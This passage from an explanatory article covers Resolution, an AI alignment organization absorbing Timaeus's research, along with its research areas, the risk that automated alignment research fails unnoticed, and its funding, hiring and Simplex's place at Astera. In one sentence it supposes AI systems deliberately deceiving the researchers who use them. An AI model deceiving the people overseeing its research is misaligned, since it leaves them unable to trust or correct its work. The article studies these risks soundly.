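SLT was Timaeus's whole research programme, but it is just part of one of the five areas listed in Resolution's launch post. The founders are interested in all five but may leave some to partner organizations.

| Area | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Learning theory | SLT, computational mechanics and other theories of deep learning |
| Scalable oversight | Debate and other ways to supervise more capable models |
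| Heuristic arguments | What a model knows, and how likely it is to do something very rare |
| Game theory | How to design rules for interacting agents, and how agents reason |
| Personas | Traits that occur together in a model's behaviour, and how training changes them |

Irving later gave 80,000 Hours a slightly different list that included complexity theory and philosophy. When asked which approach would probably work in the end, he named a combination of personas, learning dynamics and scalable oversight.

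Resolution calls its structure federated. A few research directors set their teams' direction, do their own hiring and report to Irving. The launch post does not name a director for SLT, but Murfet, who was head of research at Timaeus, is the obvious candidate.

A new team on agent foundations, the theoretical study of minds and goals, shows how independent a team at Resolution can be. Its five members follow a tradition that began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that their work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that he considers delaying superintelligence more important than technical research. He is unsure how much automation will help the team. Before joining, he also worried that Resolution's research on automation might make AI more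 capable in general, though he now expects Resolution to avoid work that would do this. The team does not want its presence to be taken as an endorsement of everything else at Resolution.

Timaeus had always kept the option of moving beyond SLT, and a federation makes that easier. Researchers' jobs no longer depend on one theory, but a team inside a larger organization can also shrink, or switch to other mathematics, without anyone announcing whether the theory succeeded.

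Irving does not plan to bet everything on the most promising area, even if time runs short. He argues that extra computing power has diminishing returns for any one project, and that people will still disagree about the deadline a week before it arrives. He also doesn't want researchers to fear suddenly losing their jobs or resources. These are sensible reasons to keep several teams going, but they would also apply to a team whose theory was not working.

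Publishing failures would be a partial remedy. Irving wants Resolution to celebrate obstacles as much as successes, as complexity theorists do with their results on why certain methods cannot settle the P versus NP problem. A careful account of where SLT fails in large models would be that kind of result, and it would be more useful to other researchers than changing direction without explanation.

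### Why the plan might fail

The most serious objection is that automated alignment research might go wrong without anyone noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) discusses this danger, and the founders cite it in the launch post. Irving, who helped publish the paper, explained the problem to 80,000 Hours by comparing alignment research with capabilities research.

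When capability research goes wrong, it produces a weak model, and developers eventually notice. While DeepMind was developing its Go program, one version seemed superhuman when it played against itself but lost badly to a person, so the team changed something and tried again. An alignment mistake might not show until the model is powerful enough to do great harm. Irving imagines that both kinds of research fail 20 percent of the time. A capability failure would set a developer back one generation of models, but there might be no chance to recover from even one alignment failure.

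Some automated alignment research does seem to work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, studied ten known problems and compared AI systems with 28 people who had experience in AI safety. But the paper limits its findings to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. It says they may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, which is the kind Resolution most wants to do.

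The founders share much of this worry. They are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not deliberately deceiving anyone. They plan to study how it could fail while trying to make it succeed, and they hope any team that discovers an obstacle will warn the others. Requiring both proofs and experiments should catch many ordinary errors, but it would not catch a shared mistake about what to prove and what to measure.

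Resolution also depends on a single funder for now, Coefficient Giving, which had supplied most of Timaeus's confirmed income. The conditions on the last $52 million concern hiring and computing, not discoveries. These conditions make sense for a young organization that does not know how fast it can grow, but they reward growth before anyone can judge the research.

Hiring may be harder than raising money. The founders say that the field has too few experienced researchers to start new organizations, and that Resolution may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. Resolution pays well above the usual rates at nonprofits and universities, though it cannot match the shares that AI companies offer. Other theory groups need similar people, including the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit led by cryptographers and other researchers who want to develop AI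 systems that are safe by design.

AISI has already lost its chief scientist and several members of its alignment team to Resolution. Irving said he left because his family needed to return to the United States. In the same interview, he said that AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior ones, and argued that many safety researchers at AI companies would do more good in government. The departures are therefore a loss for an institution that he considers important and short of experienced staff.

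The founders do not plan to hire people who still need much mentoring, and they admit that this could also reduce opportunities for junior researchers. Timaeus had put a lot of effort into teaching newcomers, and Hoogland entered the field as a trainee at MATS. The founders would like someone to create positions for young researchers with their own ideas, and they hope to work with organizations that train them. The policy may not apply to every team, because Gillen says the agent foundations team plans to hire interns and junior researchers later.

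### Simplex and Astera

Simplex did not join Resolution, although its theory was on the founders' list. It is not fully independent, because the Astera Institute, the private foundation that already supported Simplex, employs its new researchers, according to a 2026 job advertisement, Simplex's *Research Scientist*. The advertised salary was $140,000 to $200,000, and the job was in Emeryville, near Berkeley. Astera, which has an endowment of more than $3 billion, can pay researchers directly. This may explain why so few grants to Simplex appear in public records. The amount Astera spends on Simplex is not public.

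Astera's Neuro-AI programme has three parts. One studies how brain activity becomes conscious experience. Another uses ideas from neuroscience to try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Simplex leads the third, on safety. Astera calls Simplex its largest effort to make AI safer through a better scientific understanding of intelligence.

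Astera's AGI work is much more expensive than anything Simplex has described. In February 2026, Astera hired Dileep George from Google DeepMind to lead it. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) promised the work more than $1 billion over ten years. Simplex works on safety for an organization that is also trying to build AGI, the technology Simplex worries about.

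This arrangement could help show whether a brain-like approach to advanced AI is more or less dangerous than others. Astera argues that some routes are safer than others, and that learning this about the brain-like approach could change what other developers do. Simplex would be well placed to investigate, and Riechers had told Filan that he wanted research to reveal whether a line of development would go badly. But finding that the approach is more dangerous would be awkward for Simplex's employer. Better theories of intelligence could also help the AGI team directly, a risk that a reader had raised in a comment on Simplex's progress report. Astera says it considers possible harms before it releases code or publishes results.

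Simplex was expanding in 2026, recruiting research scientists for the Bay Area and London and senior research scientists for the Bay Area. It has also broadened its aim to a science of intelligence that covers brains as well as machines, which it calls "bigger than AI safety in the narrow sense". One planned project would return to Shai's old field and look for Simplex's mathematics in recordings from real brains.

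The advertisement also mentions a whole team that looks for places where the theory fails. If the team publishes what it finds, this is a good answer to the worry that an organization built around a theory will protect it. Simplex lists the project beside its search for belief geometry in large language models, where a clear failure would be most informative.

Simplex is applying its original theory to more subjects, while Timaeus's researchers have added other theories to pursue the purpose they started with. Staying with one theory suits a long scientific project with a patient funder, but it may be too slow to affect the systems that worry both groups if Irving is right about the next two or three years.

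### Where the next money might come from

Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown that partly automated research works. It expects new money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public.

Its present donors can afford to continue. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz had given away more than $4 billion, including over $600 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Moskovitz had about $11 billion of his own, and their foundation, Good Ventures, had about $10 billion more. The Resolution grant equals about a quarter of what they gave to all causes that year, although Resolution will presumably spend it over a longer period.

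Some of their wealth also comes from AI. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and that stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. The couple moved it into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Resolution's founders chose not to join an AI company because they wanted to be free to speak out if alignment looked too hard. Taking money from Anthropic's shareholders wouldn't formally limit that freedom, but Resolution's budget would then depend partly on the success of companies its founders might need to criticize.

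Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, forecasts that the next wave of funding will be $40 billion a year, more than 60 times what Tuna and Moskovitz gave in fiscal 2025. Stan says this money depends on two companies' stock market listings.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance in the next several years, but that very few people can find and assess projects for them. The post was recruiting for Coefficient Giving, so it may overstate the shortage. If the shortage is real, it favours large organizations. Coefficient Giving could commit $160 million to Resolution after one investigation, while giving away the same amount in grants of $143,200, the sum that started Timaeus, would take more than 1,100 grants.

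Resolution's founders know that the organization's size gives it an advantage with funders. They have promised to speak up for smaller groups, and the base grant includes a small budget for regrants to outside researchers and shared services. A new group with an untested theory could therefore apply to Resolution for a regrant, though Resolution might also be trying to hire the group's founders.
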